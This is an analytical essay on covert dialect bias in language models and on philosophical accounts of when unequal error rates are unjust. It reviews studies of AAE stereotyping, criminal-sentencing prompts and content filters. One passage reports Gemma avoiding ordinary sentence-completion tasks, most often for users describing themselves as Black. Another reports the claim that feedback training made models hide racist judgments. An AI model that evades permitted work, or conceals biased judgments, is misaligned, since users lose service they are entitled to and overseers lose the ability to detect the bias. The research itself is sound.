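If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the AAE text and 0.2% after the SAE text, that pair contributes log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, to the average. A positive average means that the adjective is more likely after AAE text. Words that are likely in every context don't score higher for that reason, because their overall probability cancels out in the ratio.

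*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature* in August 2024, tested 12 versions of five models: four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, two of Facebook's RoBERTa, four of Google's T5, and one version each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The main data set contains 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) with translations into Standardized American English (SAE). The researchers also compared 2,000 AAE tweets with 2,000 unrelated SAE tweets, which is more natural but lets topic affect the result. They used nine wordings of the prompt because small changes in wording can alter a model's predictions.

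### Praise for Black people, contempt for AAE

The researchers compared these covert associations with overt ones, which they measured by naming the group, as in "A person who is Black tends to be". These are the five adjectives that each of three models associated most strongly with Black people and with AAE.

| Model | When the prompt named Black people | When the prompt contained AAE |
|---|---|---|
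| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

An auditor who only asked GPT-4 about Black people would have found nothing but compliments.

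The adjectives come from a list that psychologists gave to Princeton students in 1933, asking which ones best described various ethnic groups. Later researchers repeated the study, most recently in 2012, and the answers about African Americans became more favorable over time. Hofmann and colleagues scored how well each model's ranking matched the students' top five adjectives, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a random ranking averages 0.16. They could score four models (all but GPT-4), whose covert associations scored between 0.32 and 0.47 against the 1933 answers. The scores against the 2012 answers were between 0.19 and 0.23, which is not clearly better than random.

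The researchers also say that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. I am less sure of this comparison than of the contrast in the table, if only because the two lists do not measure the same thing.

The students chose the adjectives that best described a group, while the models' lists rank adjectives by how much AAE raises their probability. If the probability of "dirty" rose from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it could top a model's list even though the model would almost never write it.

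To measure the size of the effect, the researchers subtract the average q of all other adjectives from the average q of the 1933 stereotypes. They call the result stereotype strength, and for GPT-3.5 it is 0.187. With natural logarithms, switching from SAE to AAE made the stereotypical adjectives about 21% more likely relative to the rest. Naming Black people instead of white people made those adjectives about 11% less likely.

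Stereotype strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest T5 model to 0.113 in the largest, and from 0.118 to 0.166 in RoBERTa, but it hardly differed between the smallest and largest GPT-2 models. The larger models also predicted AAE text more accurately, so unfamiliarity with the dialect is a poor explanation for their stereotypes.

Training on human feedback changed only the overt associations. The researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had no such training, and rated the adjectives on a scale of favorability from −2 to 2. The top adjectives for Black people improved from −0.22 to 1.05, while those for AAE went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that feedback teaches models to hide their racism. "Hide" suggests a motive, but the figures show only that people's corrections to what the model wrote about Black people did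 not carry over to AAE. Sharese King, one of the researchers, said in 2024 that "we don't have a solution yet", according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*.

### Jobs, verdicts and sentences

The researchers next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models rated the average occupation about 4% less likely for AAE, as if its speakers were less likely to have any job. The occupations most weakly linked to AAE included professor, psychologist and economist. Those most strongly linked included cook, guard and soldier, but also singer and comedian. Across the models, a 0.1 increase in an occupation's association with AAE was associated with a 0.78-point drop in prestige, on a scale from 1 to 9. This result comes mainly from the older models. For GPT-3.5, the association explained only 2% of the variation in prestige, which is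 not statistically significant, and GPT-4 did not provide the probabilities required for the calculation.

For the criminal cases, the prompt described a person accused of an unspecified crime, quoted a tweet as the person's words, and ended with "He should be" (or "She" or "They"). The researchers compared the probabilities of "acquitted" and "convicted" as the next word. In a second set of prompts, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between a life sentence and a death sentence.

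| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

(T5's vocabulary lacks the words "acquitted" and "convicted".)

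Before calculating these percentages, the researchers divided each word's probability by its probability in the same prompt without a tweet, to remove any general preference for one word. Suppose a model gives "life" 80% and "death" 20% without a tweet, and 78% and 22% with one. "Death" has risen by a tenth and "life" has fallen slightly, so the case counts as a death sentence, although "life" is still far more likely. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing dialects, but not for estimating how often a model would actually write "death".

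Topic also contributed to some of the differences. The gap in death sentences was 3 points when the tweets had the same meaning and 8.5 points when they were unrelated. Convictions showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of 8.5 points for matched tweets and 2.7 for unrelated ones. Two of the smaller models, the base versions of RoBERTa and T5, chose death sentences more often for SAE writers. The overall pattern is still hard to dismiss, since none of the tweets had any bearing on a crime. The models were given only a tweet, so it is unknown how much of the pattern would remain in a case with real evidence.

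### Ruling out other explanations

Lambert's speakers read a fixed passage, but tweets need a translator, who can change more than the dialect. In one published pair, "I'm finna go to sleep" becomes "I am finally going to sleep". "Finna" means "about to", so the SAE translation adds the suggestion that the writer has been waiting to sleep. Another translation replaces a reclaimed slur with "guy", and a model might react to the slur regardless of the grammar around it.

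To rule out changed meanings, an auditor can ask speakers of both dialects to check each pair, then repeat the analysis without the doubtful ones. Pairs that differ in only one feature make an even cleaner comparison. Hofmann and colleagues built such pairs for eight features of AAE, including "she parking" against "she's parking", and found that every feature raised the probability of stereotypical adjectives on average. The effect was strongest for the habitual "be" in "she be drinking", compared with "she's usually drinking", and weakest for the missing ending in "she sing".

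Informality is harder to separate from dialect. The SAE translations are more formal as well as more standard, since they often add punctuation, turn "cus" into "because" and expand "I'm" to "I am". A model might associate any casual writing with rudeness. Some of the single-feature pairs have the same weakness, since speakers of many varieties say "ain't" and drop the "g" in "chatting". Comparing "finna" with "gonna" is better, because both are informal. The unrelated tweets help too, because the SAE ones are as casual as the AAE ones and some contain swearing. With these tweets, the models' agreement with the 1933 stereotypes fell from 0.38 to 0.28, still well above the random level of 0.16. The fall would make sense if formality accounted for part of the original result.

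Unfamiliar spelling is the third possibility. The researchers randomly altered about a quarter of the words in the SAE tweets, then compared stereotype strength between the altered and clean versions. Their averages for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 are below.

| Text, compared with an SAE version | Stereotype strength | Rise in stereotypical adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| AAE tweets | 0.097 | 10% |
| SAE tweets with random errors | 0.048 | 5% |
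| "finna" | 0.070 | 7% |
| "fixin to", a Southern equivalent | 0.033 | 3% |
| "he am going", an invented error | −0.005 | none |

The random errors were much harder for the models to predict than AAE, yet they had only half the effect, so unpredictability alone cannot explain the result. Half is still a large share, and an auditor who skipped this control would have attributed the whole effect to the dialect. The researchers point out that some random changes happen to reproduce features of AAE, such as a missing "is".

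They also tested whether the models stereotyped every dialect equally. Stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English on stories that a program had converted into each dialect. In RoBERTa, though, Indian English scored almost as high as AAE (0.046 against 0.053). None of the tests in this section of the study included GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the two models that most resemble a modern chatbot, so the evidence against rival explanations is weakest for those models.

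An auditor can separate these effects by writing each post in more than two versions. Suppose a model rates the aggressiveness of some harmless posts at 2.0 out of 5 in formal SAE, 2.6 in casual SAE and 2.9 in equally casual AAE. A test that compared only formal SAE with casual AAE would give a dialect effect of 0.9, but 0.6 of that comes from informality and 0.3 from dialect. A fourth version, in casual SAE with random misspellings, would show how much of that 0.3 could come from misspelling of any kind.

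### What newer models show

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and an OpenAI model that they call GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The researchers took the majority answer from five attempts and calculated

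d = average of (SAE score − AAE score) / standard deviation of those differences

When the models rated one tweet at a time, they scored SAE tweets higher on the positive traits and lower on the negative ones. For articulateness, d was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, a medium effect. For determination, it was below 0.2, which is negligible.

The average can hide differences that run in opposite directions. If half the SAE tweets scored a point higher than their AAE versions and the other half scored a point lower, d would be zero even though dialect had changed every rating. The researchers therefore also averaged the size of the differences, ignoring direction. Every model had a gap on every trait, and Llama's gaps were the largest.

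They then put both versions of a tweet into one prompt. DeepSeek-V3's effects grew by 52% on average, and the other two models' effects grew for most traits. Other versions of Llama did not show the same consistent increase. An audit that scores people separately could therefore understate the disadvantage in a system that ranks them, such as one that compares job applicants. But Lambert's students did not know that they were hearing the same person twice, whereas a model that is given two tweets with the same content may rate them differently because the prompt asks for two sets of scores. This makes side-by-side ratings a less clean measure of what a model associates with a dialect, though they are still the right test for a ranking system.

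The choice of traits matters too. Kondapally and colleagues asked about the tweet rather than its writer, so a low score for "articulation" or "sophistication" might only mean that the tweet is informal. Informality does not explain a higher score for stupidity as easily.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model in side-by-side ratings, but reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama in separate ratings. Kondapally and colleagues present the increase as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding that overt stereotypes were milder. However, Hofmann and colleagues named Black people and showed no AAE, while Kondapally and colleagues put the name of the dialect beside a text written in it. A model could praise Black people in general and still mark down a tweet labeled as AAE.

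In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) separated what users say about themselves from how they write. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no profile, and the instruction was written in AAE, Singapore English or SAE. The models produced about 26,600 responses in total.

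Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete 1,743 of the sentences. It refused outright in only 38 of those cases and avoided the task in the rest, for instance by asking for the full prompt. It avoided the task 630 times for users who said they were Black and 116 times for users who wrote in AAE. Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a way around the model's safeguards, but this is doubtful for AAE, because Gemma avoided the task only 95 times when the user wrote in SAE and gave no profile. It did so another 848 times for users with white or Singaporean profiles. Adding any profile seems to have caused most of the avoidance, and the word "Black" increased it further.

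The groups' average differences in tone and in similarity to Wikipedia were all below 0.02, which few users would notice. Only one line of each prompt was in dialect, and the researchers drafted that line with a language model's help. The study measures the service people receive rather than a model's judgments of them. Its main lesson for auditors is that testing stated identities reveals little about how a model treats a dialect, and vice versa.

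All five of these models were either small or already behind the leading ones by late 2026, so we can't tell from the results how today's best models behave. But the results show that the problem persisted beyond the models in which Hofmann and colleagues found it.

### Whether stereotypes cause the errors

Suppose the uneven filter, which wrongly removes 15% of harmless minority-dialect posts, runs on a language model that fails a matched-guise test. The failed test doesn't show that the stereotype causes the removals. The filter's mistakes might come entirely from something else, such as too few examples of the dialect in its training data.

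Stereotypes can lead a model to misread text that contains language learners' mistakes. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) added typical learners' mistakes in articles, prepositions, verbs and spelling to three standard tests of bias, then gave the tests to five open models. In one test, the model has to identify whom a pronoun refers to. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", "him" is the housekeeper, contrary to the stereotype that housekeepers are women. Without mistakes, the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered correctly for 96.7% of the sentences that fit a stereotype and 90.0% of those that went against one. With mistakes in about 20% of the words, its accuracy fell by 2.9 points on the first group and 6.7 points on the second. The mistakes had made the sentences harder to follow, and the model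 relied on the stereotype more often.

Preposition mistakes increased the bias most on this test. Types of mistake that damaged comprehension more also tended to increase bias more, with a correlation of 0.76. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on text containing learners' mistakes, its reliance on stereotypes grew less as mistakes accumulated. This supports their explanation, because the training improved the model's reading without teaching it anything about the occupations in the test. The effects for race and religion were weaker and less consistent than those for gender.

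The models judged carpenters and housekeepers rather than the person writing, so this is not a matched-guise test. But it suggests that neglect and stereotype can combine. If a filter only partly interprets a post, its output may be a guess, and a learned stereotype can determine which way that guess goes.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that a model with negative associations about a group doesn't necessarily work worse for that group. They imagine a country with four regions, where southerners use "northern" as a term of disapproval and northerners never use the word. A program that sorts posts into positive, neutral and negative learns that "northern" is negative. If its developer removes this association to be fair to northerners, the program works no better on their posts, which never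 contained the word, and works worse on southerners' posts, a quarter of which relied on the association.

The example shows that removing a stereotype about a group may not reduce errors on that group's language. The southerners' error rate did change, though, so associations may still affect errors. Cabello and colleagues say that the expected connection between stereotypes and errors would hold only if groups used the words for themselves more often than outsiders do, or differently. They cite evidence that this is often false. For example, Democrats on Twitter mentioned Trump and the Republican Party more than Republicans did. Reclaimed slurs are an exception.

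They also compared 13 older language models. For each, they used three methods to measure how strongly "he" and "she" were linked to 60 occupations. They also measured the gap between how well the model predicted the words men would choose to complete a sentence and how well it predicted the words women would choose. RoBERTa-base had one of the stronger gender associations by one method but nearly the smallest performance gap. The researchers conclude that gender associations and performance gaps are uncorrelated. Their published scores allow six comparisons. When the direction of bias is ignored, five of the correlations lie between −0.15 and 0.19, and the sixth is 0.61. With only 13 models, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily look like zero. The data show that one measure is a bad substitute for the other, but not that the two are independent.

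The argument is also less reassuring about dialect than about names. People who write in AAE necessarily use its features, whereas a northerner may never write "northern". If a model has negative associations with "finna" or habitual "be", they can directly affect how it classifies AAE speakers' own posts. Stereotypes triggered by a dialect can therefore cause error disparity more directly than those triggered by a group's name, although evidence is still needed that they caused a given filter's errors.

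Research on hate-speech filters has found a partial link, again for posts about groups. In 2022 Elsafoury and colleagues introduced a measure of "systematic offensive stereotyping", the tendency to associate marginalized groups with profanity, and applied it to 15 sets of word embeddings. *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (Elsafoury, 2023) extended it to the language models BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. The test pairs insulting sentences with complimentary ones, such as "You are a dumb ..." and "You are a friendly ...", each ending with one of 78 words for a group. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the insulting sentence the higher probability, so 0.5 is neutral. BERT scored 0.68 for words such as "blind" and "deaf".

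Elsafoury then trained the three models to detect hate speech. Models with higher scores tended to have larger gaps between groups in false positive rates, but not consistently better or worse performance overall. None of the correlations was statistically significant. For overall performance, each correlation was based on only three models. With so few models, two unrelated measures would have a correlation above 0.9 or below -0.9 by chance 29% of the time. The gaps in false positive rates were also small, at most 2.1 percentage points. These results justify little more than further investigation of the link.

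Neither kind of bias reliably predicts the other, so each needs its own test. A matched-guise test, unlike a measurement of error disparity, needs no labels, because the model should give both versions the same rating whatever the right rating is. If the filter fails both tests, an auditor can rewrite the wrongly removed posts in equally casual SAE and see whether the filter now keeps them. If it does, the dialect made the difference, but the test doesn't show why. To find out whether a stereotype was responsible, the developers would have to retrain the filter from a different language model and compare the errors.

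## Deciding when unequal error is unjust

A site's owner can accept that its filter removes 15% of the harmless posts in one dialect and 5% in another, and still deny that this wrongs anyone. Philosophers have examined this kind of denial most closely in a debate about criminal justice. COMPAS is a program that scores arrested people from 1 to 10 for the risk that police will soon arrest them again, and some American judges consult the scores when deciding who gets bail. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica studied its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants whom police did not rearrest, 44.9% of the Black defendants and 23.5% of the white defendants had scores that ProPublica counted as high risk. The program's makers answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Long (2020) explains in *Fairness in machine learning* that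 these two findings are compatible.

### Why equally reliable flags can produce unequal errors

A model is calibrated between groups if cases with the same score have the predicted property equally often in each group. For a filter that only removes or keeps posts, the nearest equivalent is that its removals are correct equally often in each group. Suppose a filter meets that condition and catches the same share of each group's abuse, but abuse makes up a larger share of one group's posts.

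| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Abusive posts | 400 | 200 |
| Abusive posts removed | 320 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Harmless posts removed | 80 | 40 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 320/400 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 80/600 = 13.3% | 40/800 = 5% |

Group A has more removals, so a fixed share of mistakes among them produces more wrongly removed posts. It also has fewer harmless posts, so those mistakes make up a larger share of them. In general,

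false positive rate = s × (1 − v)/v × b/(1 − b)

where s is the share of abuse that the filter catches, v is the share of its removals that are correct, and b is the base rate. If s and v are the same for both groups, the false positive rates differ exactly as much as the odds that a post is abusive, which here are 2 to 3 and 1 to 4.

Unless two groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect, no model can make equally reliable predictions for both groups and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* credits this general result to two 2016 papers, one by Kleinberg and colleagues and one by Chouldechova. Base rates differed in Broward County, where police rearrested 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones.

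The owner of the filter in the table could equalize the false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each group. Raising group B's rate to 13.3% would remove about 67 more of its harmless posts. Lowering group A's rate to 5% would save 50 harmless posts but leave more abuse up, and many of the people who read that abuse may belong to group A.

### The case against equal error rates

Long denies that fairness gives the owner any reason to do this. In Long's example, a teacher grades two sections in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. A fifth of the Bs the teacher gives in each section are mistakes. The first section gets 10 Bs, two of them wrong, so 10% of the papers that deserve an A receive a B. The second gets 20 Bs, four of them wrong, so 40% of the papers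 that deserve an A receive a B. Filbert, who deserved an A in the second section but got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to suffer this mistake as a student who deserved an A in the first.

Long thinks that Filbert can complain about the mistake, but not that the teacher was unfair to his section. The teacher would have graded his paper the same way in either section, so he has no reason to wish he had been in the other one. Long argues more generally that a higher false positive rate gives a group's members no reason to prefer belonging to another group. Without such a reason, they have no complaint of unfair procedure, and if nobody in the group has that complaint, Long concludes, the unequal rates do not make the procedure unfair.

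Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend a principle that seems to favor Filbert. They hold that a decision rule is unfair if it gives unequal statistical prospects of benefit or harm to people who are equal in the features that justify different outcomes. Only abuse justifies removing a post, so everyone who writes a harmless one would have the same claim to keep it up. Long argues that this kind of reasoning confuses uncertainty with a lottery. If moderators had to remove 30 of 150 posts that they knew to be harmless, fairness would require giving each post the same 20% chance of removal. But moderators use a filter because they don't know which posts are harmless.

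What fairness does require, in Long's view, is a cut-off that gives proper weight to each person's interests. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best policy is to remove a post when

p > c / (c + a)

where p is the probability that the post is abusive, c is the cost of removing a harmless post, and a is the cost of leaving an abusive one up. With equal costs the cut-off is 0.5. If wrongful removal costs one group's writers twice as much, perhaps because they have fewer other places to speak, their cut-off should be 0.67. Long accepts different cut-offs for this reason, but not for the sake of equal error rates.

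Long also accepts two other complaints, that a tool is less accurate than it needs to be and that it is miscalibrated. If a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for Black ones, a judge who detained everyone with that score would be wrong about 20% of the white defendants and 40% of the Black ones.

Equalizing error rates can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Long points out that if officials gave money to everyone with a high COMPAS score, equal false positive rates would require a higher bar for Black recipients. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, using survey data on 18,000 American adults. They assume that screening for diabetes benefits anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. With that cut-off, doctors would fail to screen 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1%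 of Asian patients with diabetes. Cut-offs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both figures 0.7%, but doctors would then screen white patients whose risk is too low for them to benefit and turn away Asian patients who would benefit.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that error rates can differ without unfairness even when base rates are the same. In Hedden's example, each person is randomly assigned a coin and one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true probability of landing heads. The algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the probability is above 50%. For simplicity, Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

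| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The algorithm makes twice as many errors about people in room B because more of the coins there are close to even. It ignores which room a person is in, and nobody could design a better algorithm. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria of fairness that researchers have proposed, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. Hedden therefore concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

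According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu objects to calibration on the grounds that a model calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will still be miscalibrated for some other groups to which the same people belong, unless it is perfectly accurate. A score therefore can't mean the same thing for everyone. An auditor who finds that a filter is calibrated between two dialects has not ruled out miscalibration between, say, younger and older speakers of one of them.

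### How far the defense reaches

The owner of the uneven filter must do more than cite base rates, because an auditor can check whether they differ enough to support that defense. Suppose that 10% of posts in the majority dialect are abusive and that the filter catches 80% of the abuse in both dialects. Out of 10,000 majority posts, it correctly removes 800 and wrongly removes 450, so 64% of its removals are correct. Its removals in the minority dialect would be equally reliable only if 25% of the posts in that dialect were abusive. If the true figure is also 10%, only 37% of the minority-dialect removals are correct, and the filter fails by Long's standard as well as ProPublica's.

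The base rate must also come from trustworthy labels. In the earlier example, annotators who didn't know a dialect would put its base rate at 23% (250 of 1,100 posts), when it was really 9%. A company could then cite the 23%, which comes from its annotators' mistakes, to explain why its filter removes so many posts. Long raises the same problem with COMPAS, since arrests are a poor measure of crime if police watch some neighborhoods more closely than others.

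Long's comparison with course sections also fits dialect badly. Filbert's paper would have been the same in the other section, but changing a post's dialect changes its text. If a filter scores "She happy" higher than "She's happy", people who write the former have good reason to wish they wrote in the majority dialect, even if the filter is calibrated. Long could answer that they are then complaining about how the filter responds to their grammar, and that the false positive rate is only a symptom. That seems right, and it makes a matched-guise test better evidence for their complaint than the false positive rate alone.

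The base-rate defense does not apply to transcription. A filter predicts whether a post is abusive, and abusive posts may be more common in one group than in another. Transcription software has to write down what someone said, and every wrong word is a loss to the speaker. Speakers are not positive or negative cases, so a higher rate of positives in one group cannot explain the errors. Hedden's argument doesn't cover such systems either, since a footnote excludes translation software from "predictive algorithms" because it outputs no risk score or prediction. Transcription software does favor common phrases over rare ones, which resembles using a base rate, but which phrases count as common depends on the text its developers chose.

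The makers of transcription software may still have an excuse like the one in Hedden's coin example, that one group's recordings are harder to transcribe. Suppose the software gets 24% of words wrong on bad phone lines and 12% on clear ones, whoever is speaking. If three-quarters of one group's calls and a quarter of another's come over bad lines, the groups' error rates will be 21% and 15%. An auditor who compared the groups on each kind of line separately would find no gap. This would show that the software wasn't responding to accent or dialect. It wouldn't settle whether the makers should have prepared the software for bad lines, especially if they knew that its poorest users would have them.

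### Predictive justice

Hedden agrees that a fair algorithm can have terrible effects and that its owners may have good reason to change it, but thinks the injustice in such cases lies in society or in how people use the predictions. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that a model's predictions can be unjust in themselves. They hold that a model is predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately reducing its performance for advantaged ones.

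If speakers of the minority dialect are such a group, the uneven filter probably fails this test, because the even filter is available. Switching would filter out 90 fewer of the minority's harmless posts and 90 more of the majority's, so someone who only counted errors would have no reason to switch. But the error rate on harmless posts would fall by nine percentage points for the minority and rise by only one for the majority. "Disproportionate" could refer to counts or rates, and the uneven filter fails much more clearly if it refers to rates.

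Lazar and Stone give disadvantaged groups priority because, they claim, people who build instruments and models tend to treat the advantaged as the normal case. As a result, they say, everything from medical research to computer vision works better for those who are already better off, and these tools then help keep the injustice going. Designers therefore have reason both to make up for past neglect and to avoid adding to it.

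Unequal error is unjust only to the extent that someone could have avoided it, and it is more unjust if its cause is itself unjust. Lazar and Stone give the example of exam-monitoring software that works worse on darker skin partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. They also think it is worse for a state or a large technology company to endorse such a model than for a small contractor.

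One reply to Hedden is that in his coin example, the gap in error rates has an innocent cause, neither group has a history of oppression, and nothing is at stake. If people played repeatedly under the same conditions and their gains and losses depended on the predictions, the arrangement would begin to look less fair. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes another reply, according to which morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

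Lazar and Stone's reply seems to conflict with their main claim, though. If the coin predictions are not unjust partly because nothing is at stake, it is hard to see how predictive injustice can be independent of a model's effects. Their case for treating predictions separately is stronger on responsibility. A company that removes a post will cite the filter's prediction as its reason, but that reason is circular if engineers adjusted the prediction to produce the removals they wanted. Engineers who adjust predictions to promote their own idea of a just society may also bypass democratic decisions. Lazar and Stone therefore want developers to test a model across a range of reasonable cut-offs and leave the choice among them to people with the authority to make it.

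*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both track patterns of crime, burden demographic groups unevenly and operate in an unjust society. The two still seem morally different, and the paper argues that no prevailing theory of algorithmic fairness, including predictive justice, can fully explain why.

### Whether the system deepens a hierarchy

A system with equal error rates can still be unjust. In *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, Kassam and Marino (2022) call an algorithm racially discriminatory when using it hurts marginalized groups and so reinforces an existing racial hierarchy. They rely on theories that locate racism in institutions and unequal power, so discrimination in their sense requires neither bad intentions nor unequal errors. For example, if racist managers at a company promote few Black employees, a hiring program could predict promotions there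 equally well for Black and white applicants and still disadvantage Black applicants because of the managers' racism.

Better performance can even make an injustice worse. Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025), in *Moving beyond harm*, warn that more accurate facial recognition may give an oppressive system a more effective tool. The same could happen with speech recognition if developers trained a transcriber to understand African American English (AAE) as well as Standard American English (SAE), and police used it mainly to search Black residents' phone calls. An audit would show no gap in accuracy between the two dialects, but the people under surveillance would have been better off with a less accurate transcriber.

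Structural accounts can also support unequal treatment. Kassam and Marino cite the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that wrongful imprisonment does more damage to Black communities than to white ones. On this argument, the state should require a higher risk score for Black suspects than for white ones before it acts on some crimes. Long could agree, because errors would harm one group more. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, goes further and argues that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

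Whether unequal error deepens a social hierarchy is a good question, but a hard one to answer. An auditor can compare error rates in a week's posts, but evidence that a filter has deepened a racial hierarchy might take years to collect, and by then the site would probably have replaced the filter. The effect on hierarchy is also not the only concern, because a patient whose symptoms a transcriber gets wrong has a complaint even if the error doesn't affect her group's position.

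Hedden defends dealing with such effects elsewhere by comparing them to those of a charge for driving in a city at rush hour. The charge takes a larger share of a poor driver's income, but the best response may be to keep it and cut poor people's taxes, since one policy does not have to solve every problem. As Hedden recognizes, however, the people who design an algorithm usually have no power over taxes. A company that sells a filter can change the filter and perhaps advise customers on how to use it, but it can do little else.

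### Brusseau's proposal to delete the statistics

Brusseau (2025), in *Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness*, argues that researchers should abandon statistical fairness and delete their work on it. Brusseau starts from Aristotle's view that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals in proportion to their differences, and argues that researchers have made four errors. They equate fairness with equality, define it from one party's viewpoint, report only one side of an imbalance, and assume that the relevant groups are already known.

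Brusseau's best example is breast cancer, which is far more common in women than in men, so an accurate test will give false alarms to more women than men. Equalizing the false alarms would require doctors to exaggerate men's risk, which is absurd. Long and Hedden would agree, but would blame one statistical criterion rather than the use of statistics.

Another example is less convincing. Brusseau observes that more men than women are rejected for data engineering jobs because more men apply, and says that by ProPublica's logic this is unfair to men. But ProPublica compared rates, which don't rise just because a group is larger. By raw counts, even the uneven filter would seem to treat the majority worse.

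Brusseau proposes replacing group statistics with comparisons between every individual and every other, looking for inconsistent treatment. Accuracy would not matter, so "an algorithm that is always wrong can be perfectly fair". Users of a transcriber that turned everyone's speech into nonsense would still have a complaint, although Brusseau could say that it isn't about fairness. A filter that removed every post with the habitual "be" of AAE is a harder case, because it would be completely consistent. Critics would have to bring social groups back into the analysis to show that the filter is unfair. They would need to compare posts in AAE with similar posts in SAE to discover what it does, and argue that this feature of grammar is no reason to treat posts differently.

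### What turns a disparity into a complaint

None of these accounts says how many percentage points make a gap unjust. But they suggest which facts matter, and an auditor can investigate most of them.

The seriousness of an error depends on the harm it does and on what the affected person can do about it. A wrong word in a caption is a nuisance if the speaker can correct it, but the woman from Uddingston whom an automated information line cannot understand may have nobody else to ask. Prior disadvantage matters because a further loss usually hurts more when someone has already lost a good deal, and because the same neglect may have caused both losses. Prior disadvantage also helps determine which comparisons are worth auditing. As *Relative notions of fairness* makes clear, concern about differences between groups needs a reason, and so does the choice of groups. If a transcriber made slightly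 more errors for people born in March, for example, that difference would hardly add to a history of exclusion.

Whether a gap was avoidable depends on what the makers could have done at the time and what they would have had to give up to do it. The methods for splitting a gap into noise, statistical bias and variance can help, because they estimate how much of it more data or a better model would remove. A gap that nobody can reduce may still be a reason not to use the system. Long believes that abolishing a procedure is often the fairest course, and considers this plausible for most pretrial detention.

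Errors also do more damage if they keep falling on the same people. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by Creel and Hellman about a loan program that has learned, from a few chance defaults, to reject anyone named Jamila. They think the arbitrary rule is not a moral problem in itself but becomes one if every lender uses the same program and people named Jamila can't borrow anywhere. Different programs could also shut them out if their developers trained them on the same data.

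The same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose someone submits a harmless post to five sites, each of which has a 15% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the sites' errors are independent, all five will reject the post about once in 13,000 times. If they all use the same filter, all five will reject it 15% of the time. An audit of any one site would find the same false positive rate in both cases, so an auditor has to ask who else uses its filter.

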